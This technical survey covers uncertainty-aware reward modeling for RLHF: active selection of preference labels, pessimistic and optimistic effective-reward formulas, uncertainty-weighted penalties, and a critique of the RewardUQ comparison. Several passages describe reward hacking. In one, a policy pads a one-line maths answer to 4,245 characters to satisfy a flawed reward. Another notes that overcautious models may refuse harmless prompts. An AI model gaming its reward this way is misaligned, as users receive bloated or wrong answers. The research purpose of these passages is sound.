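| Offline | Starting policy | Once, after all labels are in | Random |
| Periodic | Latest policy | From scratch every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | Current policy | After every 64 labels | Random two of 16 |
| Information-directed | Current policy | After every 64 labels | Most uncertain two of 16 |

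In the information-directed algorithm, the reward model has a main head plus 100 pairs of small networks, with one fixed and one trainable network in each pair. The main head trains together with the backbone, and the 100 trainable networks then learn from the same labels with the backbone frozen. Together, the head and the small networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters, while 100 separate models would need 900 billion parameters. Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs, and the algorithm submits for labeling the pair whose choice probability varies most across the 100 network pairs. This rule, infomax, had earlier performed worse than double Thompson sampling. It may do better here because the policy improves during training, so there are fewer bad responses to waste labels on.

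Online training had a problem of its own. Win rates in earlier online methods rose for a while and then collapsed. The policy update multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by $p - \tfrac12$, where p is the predicted probability that this response beats the other one. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge:

$$p - \tfrac12 + \epsilon .$$

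With p = 0.7 and ε = 0.05, for example, the push on the better response rises from +0.20 to +0.25, and the push on the worse one changes from −0.20 to −0.15. This adjustment prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate.

The information-directed algorithm reached the same win rate as offline training with less than a tenth of the labels, fewer than 20,000 instead of 200,000. Asghari and colleagues report gains of two- to fivefold in earlier work, on a narrower range of prompts.

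The tenfold figure measures the combined effect of online training, the nudge, and using uncertainty to pick pairs. Isolating the value of uncertainty requires comparing the information-directed algorithm with the online one, which differs mainly in how it picks pairs. The paper plots both curves and concludes that online learning and uncertainty each bring enormous gains, but it quantifies only the gap between the information-directed and offline algorithms.

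The abstract also mentions a thousandfold gain, which nobody has measured. It comes from fitting a curve to the win rate w after n labels,

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac na\right)^{-b},$$

separately for the two algorithms, and extending both curves. At a million labels, the information-directed curve reaches a level that the offline curve reaches at a billion. The offline curve would have to keep its shape over 5,000 times as many labels as there were training prompts. The answer is also very sensitive to the exponents. Going from 200,000 offline labels per 20,000 to a billion per million implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed algorithm. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230.

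For a prompt that asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative, the algorithm ranked "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." as the least informative pair, and "positive" and "Neutral." as the most informative. The choice is sensible, but the heads had not yet seen any labels, so their disagreement depended only on how differently the backbone represents the two responses. Just picking two dissimilar responses might achieve part of the gain, and the experiment did not include that baseline.

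### PreferenceEKF

Robotics researchers have much smaller budgets, sometimes a few dozen answers from one person. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, extend the mutual-information rule from the mini-golf experiment to neural networks with a method called PreferenceEKF. It tracks a Gaussian posterior over 200 directions in weight space instead of over all the weights. The network's weights are

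$$\theta = \theta_* + A\,c,$$

where $\theta_*$ is the result of brief training on eight labels, the columns of A are the main directions in which the weights moved during that training, and c holds 200 unknown coordinates. The reward network has more than 4,000 weights between its two hidden layers alone. A full covariance matrix would therefore need over 16 million entries, compared with 40,000 for c.

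Each new label updates the mean μ and covariance Σ of c through an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects. The filter treats the predicted probability $\hat p$ as approximately linear in c, with gradient h, and the label y (1 or 0) as that probability plus Gaussian noise of variance V:

$$K = \frac{\Sigma h}{h^\top\Sigma h+V}, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu + K(y-\hat p), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - K h^\top\Sigma .$$

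In a one-dimensional example, the prior variance and V are both 0.07 (the paper's settings), h = 1 and the prediction is 0.5. K is then 0.5, so a vote for A moves the mean by 0.25, and either answer halves the variance to 0.035. The filter does this without revisiting old labels, whereas an ensemble retrains all its members on the full set of labels after each answer, and the Laplace approximation has to recompute its curvature.

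Zhou and Biyik ran 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each and 12 seeds. PreferenceEKF was about five times faster than an ensemble of five networks. It also predicted held-out preferences significantly better. Most of that advantage, however, does not come from asking better questions. They summarized each run by the normalized area under its log-likelihood curve, and choosing questions instead of drawing them at random changed this score as follows:

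| Method | Gain from choosing questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| MCMC on the last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

PreferenceEKF beat the ensemble by 0.05 when both used chosen questions, so it would have been about 0.04 ahead even with random questions. It learns more from each label, whether or not the question was chosen.

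The selection rule also mattered. When Zhou and Biyik replaced mutual information with the variance of votes or with total entropy, PreferenceEKF's chosen questions no longer beat random ones even on average, as the weaknesses of those two measures would suggest. When they used labels from crowd workers instead of simulated labels, no method's chosen questions beat random ones. They suspect the workers' preferences differed too much from one another.

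### AERO

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses uncertainty to decide which prompts need a rater. The policy writes 20 responses to each of 128 prompts, and each of 20 reward heads votes for the response it scores highest. If the votes for a prompt are spread widely, a rater compares two of its responses. If the heads mostly agree, the ensemble labels a pair itself. An automatic threshold divides each batch into these two groups. The ensemble's labels train only the policy, because training the reward heads on them would reinforce the heads' mistakes.

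To choose a pair for the rater, the program picks the first response by Thompson sampling and the second by the variance of its reward difference from the first. It also discards pairs that look inherently ambiguous, those for which the heads' average entropy exceeds 0.6 nats. A single head's entropy exceeds 0.6 nats when its predicted probability is between about 0.29 and 0.71.

The policies learned through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without going through a reward. The table gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a fixed reference, and the number of labels used. SEA is an earlier method that also relies on Thompson sampling:

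| Policy | Online DPO, random pairs | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO matched or slightly beat SEA with 30 to 40% fewer labels. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, the 8-billion-parameter policies hardly differed from one another or from the untrained model.

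The most convincing evidence comes from a control that sent the same share of prompts to the rater but picked them at random. Across three seeds, AERO's average win rate was higher than the control's at every label budget. The automatic threshold is wasteful, though. It sent about 46% of prompts to the rater in the main experiment and reached a win rate of 63.8 to 64.6% with about 27,000 labels, while a single run that sent only the most disputed 15% reached 66.2% with 10,400. Singhal and colleagues did not repeat the random control at 15%, so it is unclear how much of that efficiency depends on picking the right prompts.

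Removing the ambiguity filter made little difference, but the experiment could hardly have shown its value. The simulated rater always gave the same answer to the same question, so its labels contained no randomness for the filter to avoid. The filter can also discard pairs that are unfamiliar rather than ambiguous, since heads that haven't learned to judge a pair may all predict something near 0.5. Singhal and colleagues keep it off for the first 1,024 labels for a related reason, and it discarded the most pairs right after they switched it on.

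AERO saves labels but uses more computation. Over three seeds with the smallest policy, it used 81,800 labels and about 160 GPU-hours, while online DPO used 192,000 labels and about 67 GPU-hours. AERO therefore saved nearly 1,200 labels per extra GPU-hour, which is worthwhile if people provide the labels. The ensemble's own labels matched the simulated rater's in 76.4% of the cases that Singhal and colleagues checked.

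### Why selection failed in 2022 and worked later

Gleave and Irving's explanation, that their ensemble members were too similar, does not fit the later results well. The ten heads on Gemini Nano shared an entire frozen backbone, so they had even less room to differ, yet their uncertainty still helped a great deal. They also had a penalty that kept them near different starting points. Gleave and Irving's members started from different final layers too, but nothing in their training preserved the difference.

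Random label noise is not a sufficient explanation either. Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulated rater gave the same answer twice with an average probability of only 0.62, about what you would expect from a rater who chooses one response 75% of the time and the other 25%.

The methods also differed in their goals and in the comparisons they could choose from. Gleave and Irving's method picked one of 16 ready-made comparisons and was scored on its accuracy on a test set that resembled the pool. Random sampling is hard to beat in that situation because it automatically covers the kinds of pairs in the test set. Dwaracherla et al.'s method could form 4,950 pairs from 100 responses to each prompt, and it had to find the best response, not rank all of them correctly. Asghari et al. and Singhal et al. also drew fresh responses from a policy that kept improving, so new labels covered the responses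 the reward model would next have to judge correctly.

The clearest failures, on Reddit summaries and with the crowd workers, involved human labels, while the large savings all came from simulated raters. A simulated rater applies one fixed reward function to every question, and the noisy ones follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, as the learning algorithms assume. People's preferences differ in lasting ways, and an ensemble built to learn a single reward function can treat those differences as uncertainty that more labels would reduce. Repeating the comparison of random and chosen pairs in online training, but with human raters, would show how much of the saving remains.

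## Turning a reward distribution into a training signal for the policy

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both need a single reward per response, so a developer must reduce a reward distribution to one number. Hahami and colleagues show that three common ways of doing this with an ensemble (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) are special cases of one formula.

### An adversary who pays to be pessimistic

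Let p be the distribution of the reward r for one response. Imagine an adversary who may replace p with any other distribution Q. The adversary wants the average reward to be as low as possible, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Bigl\{\mathbb E_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\Bigr\}.$$

To solve this, define a tilted version of p that moves probability from high rewards to low ones:

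$$Q^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{C}, \qquad C = \mathbb E_p\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr].$$

Writing p in terms of Q* turns the adversary's total into

$$\mathbb E_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p) = \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta\log C .$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The adversary therefore picks Q*, which leaves

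$$\tilde r = -\beta\log \mathbb E_p\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr].$$

In finance, this quantity is called the entropic risk measure. It never exceeds the mean. Dorka's exponential utility, converted back into units of reward, is the same quantity with λ = 1/β.

The three familiar rules follow from the size of β and the shape of p. When β is very large, any departure from p costs too much and the effective reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, departures become free, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest reward, and the result for an ensemble is the minimum. If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance s², the average of $e^{-r/\beta}$ is $e^{-\mu/\beta + s^2/2\beta^2}$, so

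$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{s^2}{2\beta}.$$

This is the variance penalty, with its coefficient fixed at 1/(2β) instead of tuned.

Hahami and colleagues use the same β here as in the KL penalty on the policy, though they acknowledge that the two serve different purposes. The KL coefficient limits how far the policy may move, while the β here limits how wrong the reward may be. Using one value for both can make the variance penalty very large. In the first ensemble experiments, the cautious rules worked well in PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.01, and at that value the Gaussian formula subtracts 50 times the variance.

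### Eight members against two

Suppose ten ensemble members score a suspect response. Eight give it 2, and two notice a flaw and give it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the sample variance is 1.6. At β = 1,

$$\tilde r = -\log\bigl(0.8\,e^{-2} + 0.2\,e^{1}\bigr) = -\log 0.652 = 0.43 .$$

The adversary has raised the probability of the low score from 20% to 83%. Other values of β give:

| β | Exact effective reward | Gaussian formula |
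|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −1.80 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −6.60 |

At β = 1 the Gaussian formula is not cautious enough, because it leaves out the long tail on the low side. At β = 0.25 it is far too cautious. Its value of −1.8 is below all ten members' scores, so no reweighting of them could produce an average that low. The exact value can approach −1 but never fall below it.

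Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian formula as the default for small ensembles, because one low outlier can dominate the exact formula when β is small. But variance estimates from a few members are also unreliable. For Gaussian rewards, the relative error of a variance estimated from K members is about $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, which is 71% for five members and 47% for ten. If the true variance is 1.6 and β is 0.25, an error of 71% shifts the penalty by 2.3 points. The exact formula has a further problem with few members, which is that they may all miss the flaw. If each member independently has a 20% chance of detecting it, all five miss it about a third of the time, and every rule then returns 2.

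The scores also need a common zero point, because the formula treats a constant offset in one member as disagreement. The paper gives a derivation but no training experiments, so it is still unknown whether a penalty set by β works better than a tuned one.

### When uncertainty earns a bonus

The same paper contains a second derivation that reaches the opposite conclusion. It shifts all rewards so that the highest possible value is zero, and supposes that a response with reward r counts as "optimal" with probability $e^{r/\beta}$. Averaging over the uncertain reward and applying Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbb E_p[e^{r/\beta}]$. The effective reward is then

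$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}} = \beta\log\mathbb E_p\bigl[e^{r/\beta}\bigr],$$

which is never below the mean. For Gaussian rewards it is $\mu + s^2/(2\beta)$, and for the ten-member example at β = 1 it is 1.79.

A small example with β = 1 shows where the bonus comes from. A response whose reward is certainly −1 has a 37% chance of being optimal. One whose reward is 0 or −2 with equal probability has the same average reward but a 57% chance, because the exponential rises more between −1 and 0 than it falls between −1 and −2. The derivation conditions on a good outcome, which favors uncertain responses because they have a greater chance of one.

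Optimism is sensible when new evidence keeps correcting mistakes, as human labels did while REC trained its drone policies. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) uses the optimistic formula for exploration and proves that an agent's total shortfall against the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) adds that the formula must average over the posterior, which includes the agent's uncertainty. Soft Q-learning, a similar method without this average, can become exponentially unlikely to try the option worth exploring.

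With a fixed dataset, nobody corrects the mistakes. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, make the choice depend on a single sign. They fit the reward by minimizing

$$\ell(r) - \text{sign}\cdot\alpha\, J^*(r),$$

where ℓ is the Bradley–Terry loss, α > 0 is a weight and J*(r) is the best value of the KL-penalized objective that any policy could reach if r were true. The sign is +1 when new comparisons keep arriving and −1 when they do not. Among reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well, the first setting favors those that promise a lot and the second those that promise little. No variance is needed. Because J* rises with any constant added to the rewards, Mei and colleagues fix the average reward under a chosen policy at zero. They prove guarantees for both settings, for rewards that are linear in known features.

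Most RLHF runs train a policy against a frozen reward model, which makes pessimism the natural choice. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes risk due to randomness in the world from risk due to uncertainty about which model is right, and the effective-reward formula accepts either kind of distribution. Suppose every member of an ensemble predicts that half the raters value the long necklace answer at 4 and half at 0. The members agree completely, and each puts the average at 2. Pooling all these values and applying the formula at β = 1 lowers the reward to 0.67, which penalizes the answer for dividing opinion. Averaging over raters within each member first, then applying the formula across members, leaves the reward at 2. A developer may want to penalize divisive answers, but that is a decision about whom to serve and is unrelated to reward hacking.

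### Training for the worst tenth of outcomes

The entropic measure weighs all outcomes. Hahami and colleagues suggest a blunter alternative for heavy-tailed rewards, the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages only the worst share α of outcomes. For the ten members, the CVaR is 0.8 at α = 50% and −1 at α = 10%.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, train policies this way from a fixed set of comparisons, in which some behaviors appear far less often than others. To account for this, one network learns a Beta distribution for each recorded behavior, which serves as a prior on the reward. Its two parameters act like counts of wins and losses, so the distribution gets narrower with more comparisons. A second network outputs a Gaussian reward for each time step. Training draws rewards from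 these Gaussians, moves them K steps towards the values that best fit the comparisons and the prior, and penalizes the squared distance between the drawn and updated rewards. The policy then maximizes the CVaR of the total reward.

Xu and colleagues prove that their update converges to the best-fitting rewards from any starting point. If the update ran to convergence, every draw would get the same target, and the squared-distance loss would push the standard deviation to zero, as URM's regression loss does. They explain that some spread survives because the update stops early. The learned uncertainty therefore depends on K as well as on the evidence.

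In simulation, the method did produce cautious behavior. A four-legged robot had to reach a goal, and the direct route crossed a region where random noise disturbed its movements. The table shows the effect of α, with rewards closer to zero being better:

| Share of worst outcomes that the policy optimizes | Mean reward | Mean of worst tenth | Steps in noisy region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2,084 | −2,420 | 19 |
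| 10% | −1,896 | −2,215 | 22 |
| 20% | −1,993 | −2,539 | 30 |
| 100% (ordinary average) | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53 |

Moving from the ordinary average to α = 10% lowered the average reward by 128 points but raised the reward in the worst tenth by 420. At 5%, the robot spent slightly fewer steps in the noisy region than at 10%, but both rewards were lower. Replacing the learned prior with a uniform one at α = 10% reduced the reward in the worst tenth to −2,577. Since the danger in this task came from noise in the robot's movements, the test is better evidence about avoiding accidents than about handling uncertain preferences.

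Avoiding risk does not always lower the average reward. On four simulated running and walking tasks with human preference labels, the method had the best reward in the worst tenth of outcomes on all four and the best mean reward on three. Avoiding risk helped because these tasks impose occasional large penalties for going too fast or leaning too far.

Xu and colleagues also trained two language models on 10,000 safety comparisons. GPT-4o compared their answers with those of the untrained models on 280 prompts from 14 categories of harm, putting safety first:

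| Win rate of the trained model | TinyLlama 1.1B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 53.2% | 59.3% |
| Distributional preference learning | 60.7% | 62.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | 61.1% | 65.7% |

The lead over distributional preference learning is about one prompt for the small model and eight for the large one. The lead over ordinary RLHF is larger, but the researchers had selected data in which safe responses outnumbered harmful ones. This made harmful text rare, so a penalty on rare text was bound to look like a safety measure. In a dataset full of harmful examples, the same penalty might do little. The test also had no harmless prompts, so it could not show whether an overcautious model would refuse them too often.

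### Slowing the policy down where the reward is doubtful

Uncertainty can instead enter through the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Banerjee and Gopalan multiply that penalty by the disagreement σ among ten reward heads, so that PPO maximizes

$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\sigma(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} .$$

The second term changes sign once the policy makes a response less likely than the reference did. It therefore discourages moving a response's probability away from the reference in either direction, whereas an ordinary variance penalty makes uncertain responses less likely.

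Banerjee and Gopalan trained 40 small GPT-2 policies with this penalty and 40 with plain PPO, tuning both groups to end equally far from the reference policy. The task was to continue film reviews from their first few words. Scored by a larger reward model, the reference averaged 0.19, the penalized policies 0.22 and the plain ones 0.34. The penalty removed 80% of the gain, but it also cut the variance in scores between policies from 0.06 to 0.012. Banerjee and Gopalan prove that, under their assumptions, the penalized method is less likely to end up below the reference. The experiment suggests the opposite. If the scores are roughly normal, about 39% of the penalized policies fall below 0.19, against 27% of the plain ones, because the penalized policies' average gain is so small.

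SignCert-PO, a method from Ono and colleagues, leaves the reward model as it is and limits the influence of responses whose advantage would flip sign if the reward model changed slightly. The sign determines whether training makes a response more or less likely. SignCert-PO had the highest gold-model win rate in most of their settings, ahead of the ensemble with a variance penalty.

### Keeping several rewards alive

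All these methods settle on one objective before training the policy. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, keep a distribution ρ over whole reward functions and train a policy that covers them. For each prompt, the policy draws n responses, and the objective in their main version is

$$J = \mathbb E_{y_1,\dots,y_n\sim\pi}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\rho}\Bigl[\max_i R(x,y_i)\Bigr].$$

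The policy samples n responses, and its score under each plausible reward function is the reward of the best one. Suppose two functions are equally plausible, and one gives 1 to answer A and 0 to answer B, while the other does the reverse. By average reward, every mixture of A and B scores 0.5. With the best of n = 2 responses, a policy that always answers A scores 0.5, but one that gives each answer half the time scores 0.75. If the first function instead has a probability of 75%, the best policy for n = 2 answers A 75% of the time. For n = 4, that share drops to 59%, so a larger n makes the policy divide its answers more evenly.

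Training uses a score-function gradient in which a response gets credit only for raising the maximum:

$$A_i = \mathbb E_{R\sim\rho}\Bigl[\max_j R(x,y_j) - \max_{j\ne i} R(x,y_j)\Bigr].$$

If two responses score equally well on the same function, neither gets credit for it, so learning slows as the policy improves. A second version replaces the maximum with a softer average.

In the test closest to reward modeling, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on mathematics problems, with eight judges for each problem. Each judge gave a reward of 1 if the model's answer matched that judge's target answer. Six, three or one of the eight had the correct target, and the model wasn't told which. Both versions were more robust to wrong judges than ordinary policy gradients, and more robust than training on the judges' minimum reward or on their mean reward minus the standard deviation. The advantage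 carried over to AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, measured by the chance that at least one of several samples is correct.

The two pessimistic rules were unlikely to work here. When even one judge has a different target, no answer satisfies all eight, so every answer's minimum score is zero. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean fails when most judges are wrong. A correct answer that three of the eight accept has a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.48, so it scores −0.11, while an answer that nobody accepts scores zero. Such rules depend on most ensemble members being roughly right about most responses.

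Training a policy to cover several reward functions doesn't protect against a flawed one, because the policy learns to satisfy it some of the time. GX-Chen and colleagues unintentionally show this in another experiment, in which four reward functions each rewarded correct answers of a different length. The policy learned to produce all four lengths without losing accuracy, but its long answer to a one-line exercise with complex numbers ran to 4,245 characters, mostly by repeating the same two steps and praising the usefulness of imaginary numbers. Variety is useful when someone will check the samples and pick one, but a user who sees only one answer may get one that satisfies the flawed reward.

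### Errors outside the distribution

The effective-reward formula cannot correct errors that all ensemble members share, because moving probability to a reward that has zero probability under p makes the KL divergence infinite. If all ten members give a score of 2 to an invented citation whose true value is −3, the effective reward is 2 at every β. CVaR and a weighted KL penalty have the same limit, since every penalty acts only on errors that show up in the uncertainty estimate.

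Raising the penalty does not help with those errors, and it also discourages good novel responses, because uncertainty is high for novel responses whether they are good or bad. At β = 1, the response that eight members scored 2 and two scored −1 ranks below a dull one that all ten scored 0.5. If the eight were right, training favors a response that is 1.5 points worse.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tried to measure unfamiliarity more finely. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses, and its prediction error on a new response becomes the penalty. (Exploration methods use the same kind of error as a bonus.) They argue that keeping the whole distribution of selected responses close to the original policy is too conservative, since it also blocks better answers that are only slightly unusual. A 3-billion-parameter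 Llama model wrote up to 512 answers to each school mathematics problem, and they varied the weight of the penalty:

| Weight of the penalty | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward only) | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 1 (penalty only) | 81.3% | 79.8% |

The penalty removed most of the decline. But using the penalty alone worked almost as well as the best blend of reward and penalty, and it worked better on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks from other domains. Accuracy there at n = 512 was 1.7% with the reward alone, 11.0% with both and 22.1% with the penalty alone. The penalty alone favors the most typical answer, which works well when typical answers are often correct and properly formatted. These benchmarks don't include tasks where that strategy would work poorly, such as finding an unusual proof or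 an original story.

Penalties based on the networks that matched the reward model's features most closely gave lower accuracy. Yu and colleagues attribute this to those networks predicting unfamiliar responses too well.

With a fixed reward model, excessive caution also perpetuates itself. The policy stops producing the responses it has been penalized for, so raters never see them and the uncertainty about them never falls. Sending some of those responses to raters would reduce that uncertainty but require more labels.

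## Which uncertainty estimates hold up in direct comparisons

Penalties and selection rules depend on the quality of the uncertainty estimate, yet most studies adopt one estimate and judge it by the resulting policy or labeling budget. If the policy improves, the cause may be the estimate, the extra parameters of an ensemble, or careful tuning. A direct comparison trains several methods on the same data and scores their uncertainty estimates before using them. The main direct comparison for reward models is *RewardUQ*, from February 2026.

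### Four methods on the same data

The team at ETH Zurich tested four methods:

- The small-head ensemble has 20 heads on one frozen backbone, each a two-layer network with 128 units per layer. Its loss pulls every head towards its own random starting weights and centers the rewards at zero.
- The LoRA ensemble has eight adapters of rank 16, each with its own linear head.
- The dropout method trains a policy with DPO, calculates rewards from the policy's probabilities, and switches off random units to see how much those rewards vary.
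- The Bayesian linear head puts a Gaussian posterior on one layer above a frozen backbone.

DPO produces a policy and no separate reward model. But the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty also works in reverse, and gives an implicit reward

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

where Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. Twenty random dropout patterns give 20 rewards, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. If one leaves out the last term, all 20 share a zero point, because a policy's probabilities add up to one under every pattern. Ordinary ensembles need a centering term for this.

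The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), a Skywork dataset (77,000) and the Tulu 3 mixture (273,000). The backbones were general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models are Qwen3 models that their developers had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The LoRA and dropout methods take more computation, so the team ran them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. The team tuned each method on held-out UltraFeedback data and then tested it on RewardBench.

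### Confident and right, confident and wrong

Each method outputs a reward r and an uncertainty u, which give the interval r ± cu. The multiplier c was 2 for the small heads and for dropout, and 0.5 for the Bayesian head, so the same u produces an interval four times as wide for the first two methods as for the Bayesian head. The results therefore depend on both the method and its multiplier.

A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The confident-true rate (CT) is the share of all pairs that the model orders correctly and with confidence, and the confident-false rate (CF) is the share that it orders wrongly and with confidence. With w as the share of pairs in the right order, the ranking score is

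$$\mathrm{RS}_\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{CT}}{w+\alpha(1-w)} - \frac{\mathrm{CF}}{(1-w)+\alpha w}.$$

At α = 0, the score compares how often the model is confident when right with how often it is confident when wrong, and overall accuracy does not affect it. At α = 1, the score is CT minus CF. The team chose α = 0.2.

Take an invented model A that orders 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly, 480 of them with confidence, and makes 40 of its 200 errors with confidence. Its score is

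$$\mathrm{RS}_{0.2} = \frac{0.48}{0.8+0.04} - \frac{0.04}{0.2+0.16} = 0.571 - 0.111 = 0.46 .$$

Two other invented models show the trade-off. Model B is less accurate but more selective, and model C is an ordinary reward model whose intervals have zero width, so that it is always confident:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, of which confident | 800, 480 | 600, 390 | 800, 800 |
| Wrong, of which confident | 200, 40 | 400, 40 | 200, 200 |
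| Score at α = 0 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Score at α = 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Score at α = 1 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Model C gives no information about uncertainty but still scores 0.40 at the team's setting. With 90% accuracy, it would score 0.62, higher than both other models. A high ranking score can therefore come from accuracy alone.

The comparison also lacks a baseline that gives every response an interval of the same width. Under that baseline, a prediction would be confident whenever the reward gap exceeded the width, and it would score fairly well because models are usually more accurate on pairs with large gaps. Without this baseline, the comparison can't show how much a method gains from varying its uncertainty between responses.

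The second measure concerns the calibration of the bounds. The intervals on two rewards imply an upper and a lower bound on the probability that a rater prefers the first. After sorting predictions into bins by their upper bound, the expected bound calibration error is

$$\mathrm{EBCE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\max\bigl(\text{observed frequency in } B_m - \text{average upper bound in } B_m,\; 0\bigr).$$

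The lower bounds give the same error as the upper bounds because every pair is included in both orders. The measure penalizes intervals that are too narrow but not ones that are too wide, so a model that always predicts "between 0 and 1" has an error of zero. Model C's bounds equal its prediction, so its error is half the ordinary ECE.

### What RewardUQ found

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it scored lower than the small-head ensemble when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The team declines to recommend either outright.

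The starting model affected the score more than the method did. It mattered most for the two methods with a frozen backbone, which scored lower than the others when starting from a general Qwen3 model and gained the most from a Skywork model. The appendix breaks down the score and shows that Skywork models improved both accuracy and the confident-true rate. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, so the team thinks many of them could have gotten better results with a different starting model.

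The Skywork results warrant caution because the backbone had already been trained on 26 million preference pairs and may have had little left to learn from 62,000 more. Samplawski and colleagues point out that Bayesian fine-tuning becomes a compute-intensive way to calibrate a model when the model has little left to learn. Fine-tuning raised their model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, only from 91.2% to 91.8%.

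Larger models brought diminishing returns. Accuracy rose or leveled off with size, but the confident-false rate fell more slowly than the confident-true rate rose, which the team attributes to overconfidence. For example, if a larger backbone cut model A's errors from 200 to 120 but its confident errors only from 40 to 36, the share of errors made with confidence would rise from 20% to 30%. Small models' predictions clustered around 50%, but the few confident ones were also slightly too confident.

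On RewardBench the ECE typically stayed below 0.10 and the EBCE below 0.04. Tuning had limited them to 0.05 and 0.01 on data resembling the training set, so calibration may well have worsened on new data. The worst case was the small-head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where the EBCE rose sharply and the team suspects overfitting. These methods are also hard to tune by such scores. For example, the paper calls the same ensemble's centering term crucial, but the search set its weight to zero for three of the ten backbones.

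*RewardUQ* leaves out every model that outputs a variance, because it treats that variance as aleatoric. It also leaves out policy training, to keep the quality of the estimates separate from the complications of PPO and DPO. That is a fair reason, but RewardBench consists of ready-made responses, while training pushes a policy toward responses that the reward model overrates. An estimate that does well on RewardBench can therefore still fail during training. Best-of-n sampling would have been an intermediate test that needs less compute than policy training.

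### Dropout

Dropout was designed to prevent overfitting. It switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them, and developers normally disable it afterwards. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on and uses the spread of repeated scores for the same input as the uncertainty estimate. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed in 2016 that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference over the weights. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs only one network.

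A linear head shows what this spread measures. Let the reward be $\sum_j \theta_j z_j$, and let dropout remove each term with probability d and divide the remaining ones by 1 − d, which keeps the average unchanged. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \frac{d}{1-d}\sum_j \theta_j^2 z_j^2 .$$

The number of comparisons doesn't appear in this formula. Go back to the example with two features, in which all comparisons differ in the first feature and the first option always wins. With d = 0.1 and weights fitted with λ = 1, the standard deviations are:

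| Response | Method | 3 comparisons | 99 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), familiar | Bayesian linear head | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| (1, 0), familiar | Dropout | 0.29 | 1.12 |
| (0, 1), unfamiliar | Bayesian linear head | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0, 1), unfamiliar | Dropout | 0 | 0 |

Dropout's uncertainty should shrink as evidence accumulates, but it grows because the fitted weight grows. It should be highest for the feature that no comparison covered, but it is zero there because the penalty on large weights keeps that weight at zero. A deep network mixes its features, so the failure will rarely be this clear-cut, but the closer dropout is to the output, the more the network resembles this example.

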